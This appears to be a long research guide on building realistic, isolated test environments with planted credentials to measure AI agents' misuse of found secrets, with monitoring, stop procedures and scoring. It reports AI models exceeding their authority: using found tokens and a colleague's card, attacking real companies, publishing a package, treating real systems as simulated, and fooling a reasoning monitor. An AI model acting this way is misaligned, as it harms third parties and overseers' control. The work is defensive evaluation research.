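One of them probably concerned the US state of Georgia. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the model was collecting public data for an internal statistics project. Without being asked, it requested a token to query a dashboard whose information normally costs money. It obtained total vote counts but didn't enter the voter registration system or change any records.

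It isn't clear whether the model broke any rule. Curi and Isenstadt write that Georgia officials and Anthropic both said it had bypassed a paywall. But Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that the secretary of state's office said the information was available on its free public Data Hub. Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia* (2026) reports that officials saw no foul play. Both accounts could be true if the state charges for the dashboard and publishes the same totals for free elsewhere.

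The model asked for a token and received one, and it apparently did not steal anyone's password. A test that looks only for planted secrets would therefore have missed the case. Scoring it would require knowing the state's rules for the dashboard, and even the people involved seem to disagree about those.

### What a model does when it suspects a test

All these rates could be wrong if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model may raise this possibility without believing it or acting differently. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes its behaviour in real use harder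 to predict.

The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, but an example that combines them shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and misuses outside access in 3.1% of all scenarios. Its misuse rate in the 4% where it suspects nothing could be anything from 0% to 78%, depending on how many of the misuse cases fall in that 4%.

Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise suggests that suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In every run where Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm, the model had stated that its surroundings were fake in some way. The model was right, so the test may have overstated what it would do to a real company.

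A model that correctly guesses it is in a test can still develop a dangerous habit of assuming so. During training, Mythos 5 needed to pay for a ticket and had access to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without clear permission might be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox "anyway". Anthropic suggests that so much training in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they're unsure, an assumption that was wrong on the real internet.

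Anthropic tested which details matter by replaying the point where the internal research model had recognized a real company. The model backed off in 5.5% of runs with the details unchanged, but never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one or made other identifying details look fake. A test with an obviously fictional company may therefore produce more misuse than the same test with a realistic one, although this evidence comes from one decision in one transcript.

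Making a test more realistic may not be enough, because models can also mistake real systems for test replicas. The internal research model took a fast reply and a missing public storage folder as signs that it was in a replica, but both came from the real internet.

The idea that placeholder secrets and empty histories help agents recognize a test is still conjecture. Ahmed and colleagues used web domains reserved for examples and gave every fake credential a recognizable prefix. These are sensible precautions, but a model that knows the conventions could easily guess that it was in a test. AISI has suggested that an empty environment may have the same effect, and Anthropic suspects that messages from simulated people sound too much like a language model. Baek and colleagues saw agents behave as if they knew that their tasks were simulated, but that behavior doesn't show what made the tasks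 recognizable.

An experiment could settle this by changing one feature at a time. For example, half the runs could use a key containing the word "EXAMPLE" and half an equally harmless key that looks random. Researchers should compare both how often the agents use the key and how often they mention a test, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. When researchers described the question as private, 27% of Mythos 5's answers included an admission that its actions might cause real harm, compared with 13% otherwise.

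## Building a test environment with realistic disorder

A designer who adds disorder to a test has to decide how much to add and where to put it, and needs a way to tell afterwards what the agent did with it. The work takes seven steps:

1. Choose the kind of organization and the agent's role in it.
2. Set targets for the number, age and type of secrets, wrong settings and excess permissions.
3. Create the people, the systems and several years of history.
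4. Place the secrets and permissions.
5. Make the synthetic credentials work against simulated services.
6. Record everything in a ledger that the agent can't read.
7. Compare the finished environment with the targets.

Designers should set the targets before running any tests, because after watching an agent they could easily drift towards amounts that give an interesting result.

### The company and its past

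An agent's role determines which kinds of disorder it can encounter, and the company's rules define what counts as overstepping. Noyan wrote a policy for a fictional software company that lists each department's tools, usual work and outside contacts. The policy forbids agents in any department from writing to a database. Noyan also had the language model include production incidents, end-of-quarter rushes and occasional typos in the requests to make them read like real office messages. For the failing build, the designer needs a rule about who may use the package server's tokens and a request from a developer who wants the build fixed today.

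Simulated employees' access should follow from their employment history. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) describes a simulated company in which a dated employment record determines each employee's access rights. The simulator stores people, accounts, projects and events in a graph that software can query for any date. A designer could use the same structure to find every account that should have lost a permission when its owner changed teams, and then leave some of those permissions in place.

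Ordinary code should set the facts, and a language model should only write the text. *OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) describes a company simulator built this way. The code sets who is on call or who owns a ticket, and the model writes the chat message about it. Flynt compared this with a method in which a model writes each document from the previous one. On ten incidents, the simulator's texts scored 0.46 higher for agreement with the facts, because the other method copied invented details from one document to the next. Code should also generate the secrets, because a model that writes both a settings file and the chat message about it may invent two different tokens. *AgentCyTE* (2025) reports a similar problem with network scenarios, and checks the model's output against a fixed format before using it.

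Disorder is more convincing if it has a cause. *SynthCorp* (2026) generates a company's data by running events on a virtual calendar. In its example, a coffee shop upgrades its menu on the third day, and the finished sales table still has blank milk choices that nobody filled in. A stray token can have a cause too. A developer pastes it into a settings file to get a late release out, removes it the next morning and moves to another team a year later. The token still works and is still in the Git history.

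### Services, ledger and checks

A test can measure a synthetic credential's reach only if the simulated service recognizes the account, looks up its permissions and carries out the request inside the simulation. Era by Eon, the simulated company that Sadon and colleagues used, does much of this. Its copy of Amazon's cloud covers 23 services, including the one that manages accounts and permissions, and responds to 868 of the 2,403 operations that Amazon publishes for them. If an agent tries one of the other 64%, the request fails even though it might have worked with a real key, so the test could understate the key's reach.

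In a few of their tasks, the gateway reports that a change succeeded without carrying it out. This keeps the data fixed, but an agent that used a found key to grant itself another permission would never receive it, so the test would not show what the agent could reach with that permission. Chen and colleagues let changes take effect and compare the workspace before and after, but up to seven tasks in each run became impossible to grade because an earlier task had altered the same records. A designer can avoid this by starting every run from a fresh copy.

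Dead secrets also need services behind them, so that a revoked token produces the error the real service would give. If every dead secret points to a server that doesn't exist, the agent can tell which secrets are live without trying to log in.

The ledger is the designer's answer key and should list each secret's account and permissions, whether it works, when and why somebody left it there, the location of every copy, and who may use it. Chen and colleagues attach similar hidden labels to every message, calendar entry and file. Era's gateway also logs which planted records the model saw, by searching the results the model received for a string unique to each record. If a secret has several copies, the log should also record which file the agent opened.

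The last step is to check that the environment matches the ledger and the targets:

- Run a secret scanner and compare its count with the ledger.
- Try every secret, including the dead ones.
- Complete the agent's task without any stray secret.
- Compare the spread across machines and repositories with the targets, as well as the totals.

Test environments are worth trying out because designs often fail in practice. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 1,840 simulated networks designed so that an attack would work. When they ran the attacks, only 1,148 (62%) succeeded from start to finish. Prinos and Brush run seven automatic checks before each experiment, for problems such as unreachable machines and expired logins, because a failed experiment can waste up to four hours.

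### Four ways to produce disorder

| Method | Realism | Cost | Privacy | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample faults from measured rates | Correct totals, but faults have no cause | Low | No real data | Exact with the same random seed |
| Simulate years of staff changes and hurried repairs | Faults fit the company's history, but totals may be wrong | Moderate | No real data | High if code decides the facts |
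| Copy and sanitize a real organization | High for everything the tool copies | Low for accounts, high for files and chat | Structure may identify the organization | Exact, but the copy is hard to share |
| Test in a consenting organization | Highest | High | Agent may see real personal data | Low, because the network changes |

Sampling is the simplest method. The designer gives each repository a 32.2% chance of holding a secret, draws the number of secrets, and places them at random. But the draws are independent unless the designer links them, so the key to the payment system may end up on the laptop of someone who has never worked on payments. An agent that reads the surrounding files would find no reason for it to be there.

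A simulation supplies the events that explain why the key is there. When an employee leaves Flynt's simulated company, the software reassigns their open incidents, marks as ownerless any systems that only they understood, and by default schedules a replacement for 14 days later. A designer could add a rule that closes the employee's personal account but leaves any token in a build job active.

The published simulations are too short for this purpose, though. Chen and colleagues simulate six months. Flynt's reference run covers 60 days, as does *GroundEval* (2026), which has 72 people and 22,530 events. None of these can produce a key that somebody created three years ago and forgot. Running them for longer wouldn't be enough, because five people left during Flynt's 60 days, and at that pace about 150 would leave in five years.

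A simulation also needs calibration, and GitGuardian's retests of leaked secrets allow a rough calculation. If a company leaks x working secrets a year for four years, and they survive at the rates GitGuardian found for 2022 to 2025, the number still working at the end is

x(0.64 + 0.66 + 0.70 + 0.77) = 2.77x

To end with 75 working secrets, the company has to leak about 27 a year, or 108 in total. Only 33 would have stopped working, so 69% would still work, compared with roughly 12% in real counts. Revoked keys therefore can't explain most of the secrets that scanners count as not working. Many were probably test data that never opened anything, as at GitHub, and others may work but can't be checked from outside. A simulation that includes only departures and revocations would produce far too high a share of working secrets, so it also needs developers who write sample passwords for tests.

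Copying a real network can capture disorder that nobody thought to simulate. *LudusHound* (David, 2025) describes a tool that reads the accounts, groups, permissions and logins that BloodHound collected from a real Windows network, then builds working machines with the same relationships. This takes a couple of hours, or less if the user copies only one attack path. When David published it, the tool didn't copy certificate services, so it wouldn't have reproduced the setting that CISA's red team exploited at the government body. It also copies only the directory's objects and permissions, which would leave out the password in a text file at the water utility.

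To sanitize a copy, a designer has to replace each real secret with a synthetic one in the same format, and use the same replacement wherever that secret appears. Replacing names is less effective, because an unusual arrangement of departments and servers may still identify the company, and a list of its real weaknesses is useful to an attacker. These problems help explain why researchers have so little real data to share. Flynt notes that the standard public collection of company email, from Enron, is two decades old and has no accompanying tickets or incident records.

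A consenting organization's network has real disorder, and its staff may react. But nobody has a complete list of its faults, and the organization should fix the ones that the test finds, which changes the network for the next agent. For most tests, it is sensible to simulate the history, add sampled faults until the totals meet the targets, and compare the result with a sanitized copy of at least one real organization.

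### Generators of Windows networks

Researchers have worked on realistic permissions for Microsoft's Active Directory longer than for any other system. *ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) generates a graph of a network in three stages.

The software first builds an orderly company. It creates departments, users, groups and computers, and sorts them into tiers, as Microsoft recommends. The top tier controls the whole network, and ordinary staff and their computers are near the bottom. It then adds the normal permissions and logins. Administrators may control machines in their own tier and below, but they shouldn't log in to lower machines with their powerful accounts, because anyone who controls such a machine could steal the credentials.

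In the last stage, the software breaks these rules. It gives random users logins on computers in a lower tier, or lets ordinary users run commands on computers in a higher one. The designer sets the number of each kind of violation as a percentage of users, so a 1% setting in a network of 30,000 users produces 300 misplaced logins.

Nguyen and colleagues compared ADSynth's graphs with the directory of one university, which had about 100,000 nodes. In both the university's graph and ADSynth's secure setting, about 0.02% of regular users had a path to full control of the network, and more than 80% of the shortest such paths ran through a few choke points. In graphs from two older tools, DBCreator and ADSimulator, the busiest node carried only 20–40% of the paths. To close all the shortest paths, a defender would have to remove 29 links in ADSynth's graph, a number similar to the university's,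 and about 600 in ADSimulator's.

Some of these matches are weak evidence. The busiest users had about 20 logins in both networks, but ADSynth has a setting for that maximum. The rest of the distribution didn't match, since all of ADSynth's top 30 users had more than 17 logins, while many of the university's top 30 had fewer than two. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which could matter a great deal for reach because Powell found that credentials left behind by logins multiplied the links between machines about sixtyfold. A comparison with one university also can't show whether the generator resembles a bank or a small software company.

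Some researchers still use the older tools. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) generates its test networks with DBCreator and ADSimulator. It partly makes up for their limits by tuning some of the networks to resemble a real university and by running experiments with both real and random login data.

A test also needs running machines, because an agent can't log in to a graph. Secframe's *BadBlood* fills a real Windows domain with thousands of users, groups, computers and permissions. The result differs every time, so a designer has to save a copy of the finished domain to repeat a test. Game of Active Directory, or GOAD, is a ready-made practice network whose main version has five machines, according to OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory*. It has far more vulnerabilities than a normal company's network, and its documentation,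 Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*, warns that as a challenge it is "too easy due to the number of vulns". Prinos and Brush, who extended it to eight machines, call their version a controlled testbed rather than a full imitation of a company.

These generators cover accounts and permissions, but not the secrets in code, chat and files. ADSynth starts from sensible rules and then adds a measured number of exceptions, and this method would still work well for repositories and cloud accounts.

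### A software company of 50 people

Suppose the company has 200 internal repositories, 50 laptops and 20 build runners. Most of the targets below apply GitGuardian's rates to these numbers. The password and login rates come from Verizon's data, and the age of cloud keys comes from Datadog.

| Item | Target | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with a secret | 64 of 200 | 32.2% |
| Distinct secrets in those repositories | 450 | About seven per leaky repository |
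| Distinct secrets in the whole company | 625 | 72% of incidents involve code |
| Where they are | 425 only in code, 175 only in other tools, 25 in both | 68%, 28% and 4% |
| Working secrets | 75 | 12% |
| Secrets on each machine | 39 machines with up to 10, 10 with 10–20, 9 with 20–50, 8 with 50–100, 4 with more than 100 | Machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2 |
| Copies of a working secret on one machine | 8 on average | Possibly too high |
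| Cloud users whose active key is over three years old | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Staff who reuse a password | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| Cloud administrator without multifactor login | One, in 37 of every 100 generated companies | 37% of organizations |

The last row measures organizations, while the others measure accounts. A designer who builds only one company therefore has to choose whether it has this fault, but one who builds several versions should include it in about a third of them.

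The designer should spread the 450 secrets unevenly, for example by putting two in each of 40 repositories, seven in each of 18, and about 40 in each of the remaining six. The average of seven per repository comes from real data, but this spread is only a plausible guess.

The share of secrets that work in the test environment should depend on what they open. On the exposed GitLab servers, GitGuardian found 1,200 cloud credentials, 47% of which worked, and 3,100 data storage credentials, 4% of which worked. In an environment with 450 secrets, that scales down to nine cloud keys, four of them working, and 24 storage credentials, one of them working. In container images, 32% of the storage credentials worked, so a secret in a finished image should be much more likely to work than the same type of secret in source code.

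On average, the infected machines had 4.8 distinct secrets each, so the company's 70 machines should have about 335 between them, with many appearing on several machines. Copying repositories to laptops will produce much of this overlap. Nobody seems to have measured how many secrets exist only on laptops. It is simplest to draw all 335 from the company's 625 secrets, although this leaves out personal tokens. GitGuardian hasn't published separate distributions for laptops and build runners, so the designer might choose two laptops and two build runners as the machines with more than 100 secrets.

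The targets for chat and tickets are hard to reconcile. At GitGuardian's rates for Slack and Jira, a company with 100 channels and 20 Jira projects should have secrets in only about four of these places. But the table puts 200 secrets in tools outside code, so each of the four would hold about 50. Spreading the secrets over 20 places seems more natural, but it makes an agent that reads a single channel more likely to find one. The designer should record this choice and try both versions.

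The 12% validity rate is also a minimum. If the true rate is about a third, the company has roughly 210 working secrets. A second version of the test environment with that many would show how much the uncertainty matters.

For the failing build, one of the 75 working secrets is the colleague's package-server token. The token appears in an old settings file on the developer's laptop, in the Git history and in a chat message from 2023. It can both download and publish packages, and the company's policy allows only the colleague to use it. The designer adds two expired tokens for the same server.

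### How a badly built environment gives itself away

An agent that tries secrets at random in this company should fail almost nine times out of ten. If the login records show hardly any failures, either the designer left out the secrets that don't work or the agent has a way to recognize them.

In some test environments, every clue leads to the goal. The designer can check for this by following each working secret and recording what it opens. In the example, most of the 75 should open something unrelated to packages or builds. Jiang and colleagues place each of their attack paths in networks with four different amounts of background equipment. A designer could similarly vary the number of irrelevant secrets to see whether a result depends on having too few of them.

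A secret scanner can often reveal that some of the secrets in the environment look like placeholders. Many scanners discard strings that contain words such as "example", so a scanner that reports far fewer secrets than the ledger lists may have discarded the rest as placeholders. The transcript may also show that the agent dismissed them as fakes. Replacements should have the right length, characters and prefix, but the designer must make sure they don't work anywhere outside the simulation.

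Dates are easy to get wrong. Copying files into a container can give them all the same date. Dates can also contradict each other, for example if someone replies to a message before it was sent or edits code before joining the company. Flynt's simulator gives each employee a separate clock and moves the clocks forward together when people interact, so a reply can't come before what prompted it.

A short history can make an environment look like bait even if it has the right number of secrets. Flynt's 60-day run produced 3,960 Slack threads, Jira tickets and Confluence pages. If 200 secrets were spread among them, about one item in 20 would contain one. Five years at the same pace would produce about 120,000 items, and the same 200 secrets would appear in only about one in 600. The designer therefore needs a lot of dull material, including the 136 repositories without any secrets. If an agent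 starts describing the company as a hacking exercise, that is another sign that the environment looks like bait.

### Does seeding manufacture the misconduct?

A critic could object that a researcher who plants tokens creates the misconduct the test reports, since an agent can't misuse a token unless somebody leaves one. This is partly right. The agent's willingness to misuse tokens is w = u/n, where u is the number of misuses and n is the number of tokens it found. Planting twice as many tokens can double u without changing w, so a headline such as "the agent misused 40 credentials" means little without the number it found.

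The objection is weaker against w, because an agent doesn't have to take an opportunity. In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, every model had the same opportunity, but only the one trained to cheat took it.

Planting a secret where the agent is sure to see it can be good practice. Suppose an agent would find the colleague's token in 5% of ordinary runs and use it in 3% of the cases where it found it. In 1,000 runs, it would find the token about 50 times, and the researcher would have a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of seeing no misuse. If the token is in a file that the agent has to open, 1,000 runs provide 1,000 observations. The researcher then has to multiply the measured misuse rate by 5%, the share of ordinary runs in which the agent would find the token, or the test will overstate the risk twentyfold.

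But the placement might also change w. A token right next to the package server's address could look as if it were meant for the agent, and an environment full of passwords could look like a game in which the agent is supposed to use them. The researcher can test this by running the same task with half, the same and twice the normal amount of disorder, and by moving the token further from the files the task requires. If w stays about the same, seeding isn't creating the behaviour. If w rises with the number of secrets, the critic has a point, and only the result at the measured density is a fair estimate for a real company.

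The task also shouldn't push the agent towards the token, so the request shouldn't mention it and the agent should have an acceptable way to finish without it. Sadon and colleagues pair several of their tasks with a "safe twin", which is identical except that the company's records include a real approval for the action. For the failing build, the twin would include a note from the colleague that lets the team use the token. An agent that uses the token in both versions is ignoring whether it has permission, and one that refuses in both is too cautious to be much help. If agents use the token only when the note is there, the test will find no misconduct, however many tokens are planted.

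## Keeping a realistic environment isolated and harmless

A realistic test environment makes it harder for an agent to notice that it has left the test. A login page looks much the same whether it belongs to the simulated company or to a real business. After its July 2026 incidents, Anthropic said that cyber ranges often include realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence that a model is outside the simulation.

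Bayes' rule shows how this works. If a model sees some detail D, the odds that the system in front of it is real become

odds(real | D) = odds(real) × P(D | real) / P(D | simulated)

Suppose the prompt says there is no internet access, so the model initially puts the chance that a given system is real at 0.1%. It then finds a website with years of customer records, which we can assume every real company has. The chance that this site is real rises to about 9% if only 1% of simulations include one like it, but stays at about 0.1% if 90% do. A good simulation therefore leaves the model relying mostly on its prompt, and in Anthropic's tests the prompt was wrong.

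Models can also misread evidence about their environment. Mythos 5 treated the 2026 date on its computers as proof that its environment was staged. The isolation has to hold even if the model never correctly identifies its environment.

### Two names that led to the real internet

Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because Irregular had given a fictional company a name that a real website already used. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models, also in a test by Irregular, broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site.

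The second fault was in a made-up company's setup instructions, which Mythos 5 found during its test. They told new developers to install a PyPI package that did not exist. Anyone can publish a package on PyPI under an unused name, and Mythos 5 published one under the name in the instructions.

The company's name was already in use and the package's name was not, so a designer who checked only for existing use would have caught the first fault and missed the second. The check should cover whether a name leads to anything outside the simulation, including anything a stranger or the agent could create there later.

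Checking by hand isn't enough for a large environment. If a simulated company contains 200 invented names and each has a 2% chance of leading somewhere real, the chance that at least one does is 98%.

### Checks before the run

Neither name would have done any harm if the environment had been offline. Anthropic says it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. A designer should make eight checks, the first four of them before the agent starts:

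1. The environment contains no real secrets or personal data.
2. No name or address leads to the real internet.
3. Every outgoing path is closed, apart from the ones the test needs.
4. The model has a truthful written scope.
5. Somebody or something monitors the run live.
6. A stop procedure says who or what ends the run, and when.
7. Each run has its own credentials.
8. Anyone affected by a mistake hears about it quickly.

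For the first check, the designer can scan a copy of the finished environment from a computer with internet access, using a scanner that tests whether secrets work. It should find no working secrets. If the scanner can't test a secret, the designer can compare its fingerprint with those of the organization's real secrets. The key for the model's own API is easy to forget, and Anthropic now asks its partners to keep that key outside the environment.

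Some tests need very little that could cause harm. In CredLeakBench, the phishing test by Ahmed and colleagues, all 15 services are fictional and run in a local simulator. The agent can open pages, submit logins and forms, reply to emails and, in some scenarios, check a link. Even the insecure connections are only text on a page, so no criminal receives a password the agent gives away. But a test with so few tools can't show how much an agent could access with a credential it found.

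For the second check, software should extract every domain, network address, package name, email address and phone number from the environment, including those in text that a language model wrote. The designer then looks them up from outside the sandbox and makes sure that each one the agent might use has a counterpart inside. In the failing build, the simulated package server should hold every package that the company's instructions mention. The designer should repeat this check before each series of runs, because someone may have since registered a name that was previously unregistered.

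The third check has to cover the services the agent may use as well as the agent's own computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), sandboxes without internet access could still contact an internal package server, which had its own connection for downloading packages. For the failing build, it would be safer to download the packages in advance and disconnect the server.

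Anthropic asks partners to confirm the configuration before every evaluation. Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. They should do this offline and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Sophos, a security company, advises assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until the containment is shown to prevent it.

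### A truthful scope that doesn't spoil the test

The scope should state which systems the agent may use, what it may do there and where the network boundary is. Anthropic recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" over the claim "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, whereas the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

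A prompt can set some of a test's limits and still omit an important one. In AISI's July test, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't. AISI had also enabled internet access, but the prompt didn't explain how the agents could use it. According to OpenAI, AISI considers this a possible cause of what followed.

A designer testing willingness also has to avoid telling the agent which behavior is being tested. In the failing build, the designer could instruct the agent to use only the laptop, the company's servers and the package libraries in the build settings. A real employer might well say the same, so the instruction is truthful without revealing the test. It shouldn't mention the colleague's token, because a rule about tokens would probably hide what the agent would do without that rule. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 4.7 never acted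 against the real company when a note from the operator forbade access.

### Monitoring and stopping a run

A test with planted credentials needs a monitor that responds differently to two kinds of misconduct. If the agent logs in with the colleague's token inside the simulation, the monitor should record it and let the run continue, because the test measures this behavior. If the agent tries to contact anything outside the simulation, the monitor should block the attempt and end the run.

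The monitor should judge the agent's actions against the written scope rather than rely on the agent's explanation. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, one that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. The company's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

Detecting a problem quickly doesn't help much if stopping it takes hours. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training got limited internet access because of a wrong setting. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half more hours. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) had reported that OpenAI's new tools would pause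 a job automatically if staff couldn't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. It isn't clear why the automatic pause didn't stop this job sooner.

OpenAI has since built a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If the system fails, the output of frontier models in research stops too. Stopping when the monitor fails is a sensible default for any test environment, because otherwise a run with a broken monitor looks the same as a run without problems.

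The agent at PocketOS deleted the data in nine seconds, so even 35 seconds would have been too slow. The monitor has to decide whether to allow an irreversible action before it runs.

### Separate credentials and notification

In AISI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left where anyone could read it. Giving each run new credentials and revoking them at the end prevents much of this reuse. The designer can keep the format, location and permissions the same and change only the random characters, so the runs remain comparable. Because each run's tokens are unique, finding a token from run 17 in run 18 shows that the runs aren't isolated from each other. Revoking these credentials doesn't remove accounts that an agent creates for itself on real services, so someone has to look for those after any run that reached the internet.

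Designers can notify affected parties faster if they have a contact list ready. Anthropic identified its first three incidents by July 24 and notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27, although it was still trying to reach one of them on July 30. AISI found the activity in its own test on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI says it heard from AISI on August 3. The list should include the model's developer, the operators of any public service the agent could plausibly reach, and the owners of systems it might damage.

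In its public October report on milder cases, Anthropic didn't name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This protects the organizations but makes Anthropic's account harder for outsiders to check.

### What safety costs in realism

Nobody can register domains that end in ".example" or ".test", and a fake key with "EXAMPLE" in it won't alarm anyone who finds it. But a model may recognize either one as a sign that it is in a test. For a sealed environment, the designer could buy an ordinary-looking domain, leave it unused on the real internet, and plant random, unmarked keys. The designer could still identify the keys if they leaked by keeping a list of their fingerprints outside the environment. If the environment connects to anything real, such as the Slack workspace that Baek and colleagues used, marked secrets seem the better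 choice, because a stranger may see them.

Live internet access is harder to replace. AISI allowed it so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. But in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This figure is more meaningful than Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, but it applies only to a hacking test without the usual safeguards.

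A stored copy of the web is a reasonable compromise for many tests. An agent can read documentation and download packages from it, but can't open an account or submit a form that a real person will receive. However, the copy goes out of date, and a missing page could show the agent that it isn't using the live web. The failing build needs only some packages and their documentation, so live access would add little.

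Real company data would make the environment more convincing, but the company's consent doesn't cover everyone in its files. Customers and former employees may have written some of the messages, and nobody asked for their consent. Isolating the environment doesn't solve this. Unless the model runs on the designer's own computers, everything the agent reads goes to the model's developer through the one connection that has to stay open. Using sanitized permissions and invented messages avoids most of the problem, but it loses the real messages that explain where a stray token came from.

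### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Both companies have published new rules. Anthropic paused its hacking tests in July and, on August 31, announced requirements for partners that apply to any organization testing unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. OpenAI described its approach in *Securing our frontier model training environment* in October and *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

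| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | None for internal evaluations, and none by default for partners' hacking tests | None in frontier training, which uses a stored copy of the web |
| Testing the isolation | The model tries to get out before partners begin | Groups of its strongest models keep testing it |
| Monitoring | A live monitor blocks attempts to escape | Monitors cover all use of frontier models in research |
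| Stopping | The monitor ends the task and alerts a person | Internet contact stops the job automatically |
| Review | Partners check the configuration before each evaluation and confirm that the task has a solution | A safety review comes before staff use and again before release |

Anthropic's first changes were too narrow. Its August rules cut internet access for hacking tests, with exceptions if the company and the partner could reliably detect and stop a run that left its scope. The October cases included one in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

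OpenAI also needed more than one attempt to isolate its research systems. It had already tightened them when the September incident happened, and it then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it added two independent layers of blocking. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models used hundreds of billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to test the new isolation. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. Few other test designers could run a search on that scale, so they have more reason to keep their environments fully offline. OpenAI says complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

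Monitoring during training can also teach a model to avoid detection, because the model learns from being blocked. Anthropic modified its training monitor to reduce this incentive. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some still awaited manual review at the end of August. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI describes that standard as a long-term aim.

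These rules make the tests safer but less like deployment. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model, it leaves the isolated environment and can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of employees' work with its coding agent, Codex. These replays can show what the model would do in situations employees have already encountered, but they include a colleague's stray token only if an earlier agent came across one. A sealed environment with planted credentials can include that situation in every run.

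## Scoring, comparing and reporting results

The most direct way to measure what a clean sandbox misses is to run the same agent on the same tasks in clean and disordered versions of one environment. For the failing build, the clean version contains the code, the build tools and the expired login. The disordered version is the simulated company of 50 people, with its 625 secrets. The model, instructions, tools and time limit stay the same, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the disorder.

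### Adding one kind of disorder at a time

Comparing only these two versions wouldn't show which kind of disorder mattered. The designer therefore also needs versions that add one kind to the clean environment:

| What the designer adds | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Stray secrets, both working and expired | The agent can find other logins |
| Excess permissions | Each login opens more |
| Irrelevant files, messages and repositories | The agent searches longer and opens more files |
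| Defenders, alerts and account lockouts | Fewer long attacks succeed |

Some kinds of disorder matter only in combination. Suppose the colleague's token can download packages but not publish them. Adding the token to the clean version lets the agent reach the package server. Giving the colleague's account permission to publish changes nothing without the token, because the agent can't get into the account. With both, the agent could publish a package that production servers install automatically. To catch such combinations, the designer should also start from the fully disordered version and remove one kind at a time, which makes ten versions in all.

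Irrelevant material added to a test mustn't make the task impossible. *DuMateBench* (2026), a test of office agents, adds outdated drafts, duplicate records and unrelated documents without altering the files the task requires.

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026), the closest published experiment, varied only this kind of disorder and had no planted secrets. It rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one. Three agents did eight tasks, sometimes with all of the hundreds of files that the employee in that job could see, and sometimes with only the few an expert had selected, typically nine. With all the files, the agents read the evidence they needed 72.8% of the time and met 68.0% of the scoring criteria, compared with 90.4% and 76.7% with the selection. When they found the evidence, they performed about equally well in both conditions, so the difference came from searching.

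Irrelevant material might hide stray secrets in the same way. But the agents also read nearly twice as many files and records per run when they had everything (28.6, compared with 15.2), which would give them more chances to come across a secret by accident. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, so this kind of disorder is worth testing separately.

Hua and Lian alternated between the two conditions over the same period. Alternating matters even more when a test includes defenders, because commercial defence software can change its behaviour within days. The designer should also keep the attacker's record of each blocked action. In Prinos and Brush's lab, the attacking software recorded 15 actions that the defence had stopped, two of which were missing from the defence's logs.

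### Six scores

Each run should produce six scores:

| Score | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Systems reachable in principle | Compute the closure of the agent's starting permissions from the ledger |
| Systems reached | Count the systems where the agent read, changed or ran something |
| Secrets seen | Count the distinct secrets in the output the model received |
| Secrets used without authority | Count those the agent tried although the ledger doesn't let it use them |
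| Severity of the worst access | Rate the most harmful thing the agent did |
| Task success | Check whether the agent did what the user asked |

The first score doesn't require running an agent, so the designer can compute it for all 16 combinations of the four kinds of disorder. (Defenders change it only if they block a path outright, for example by rejecting logins from laptops.)

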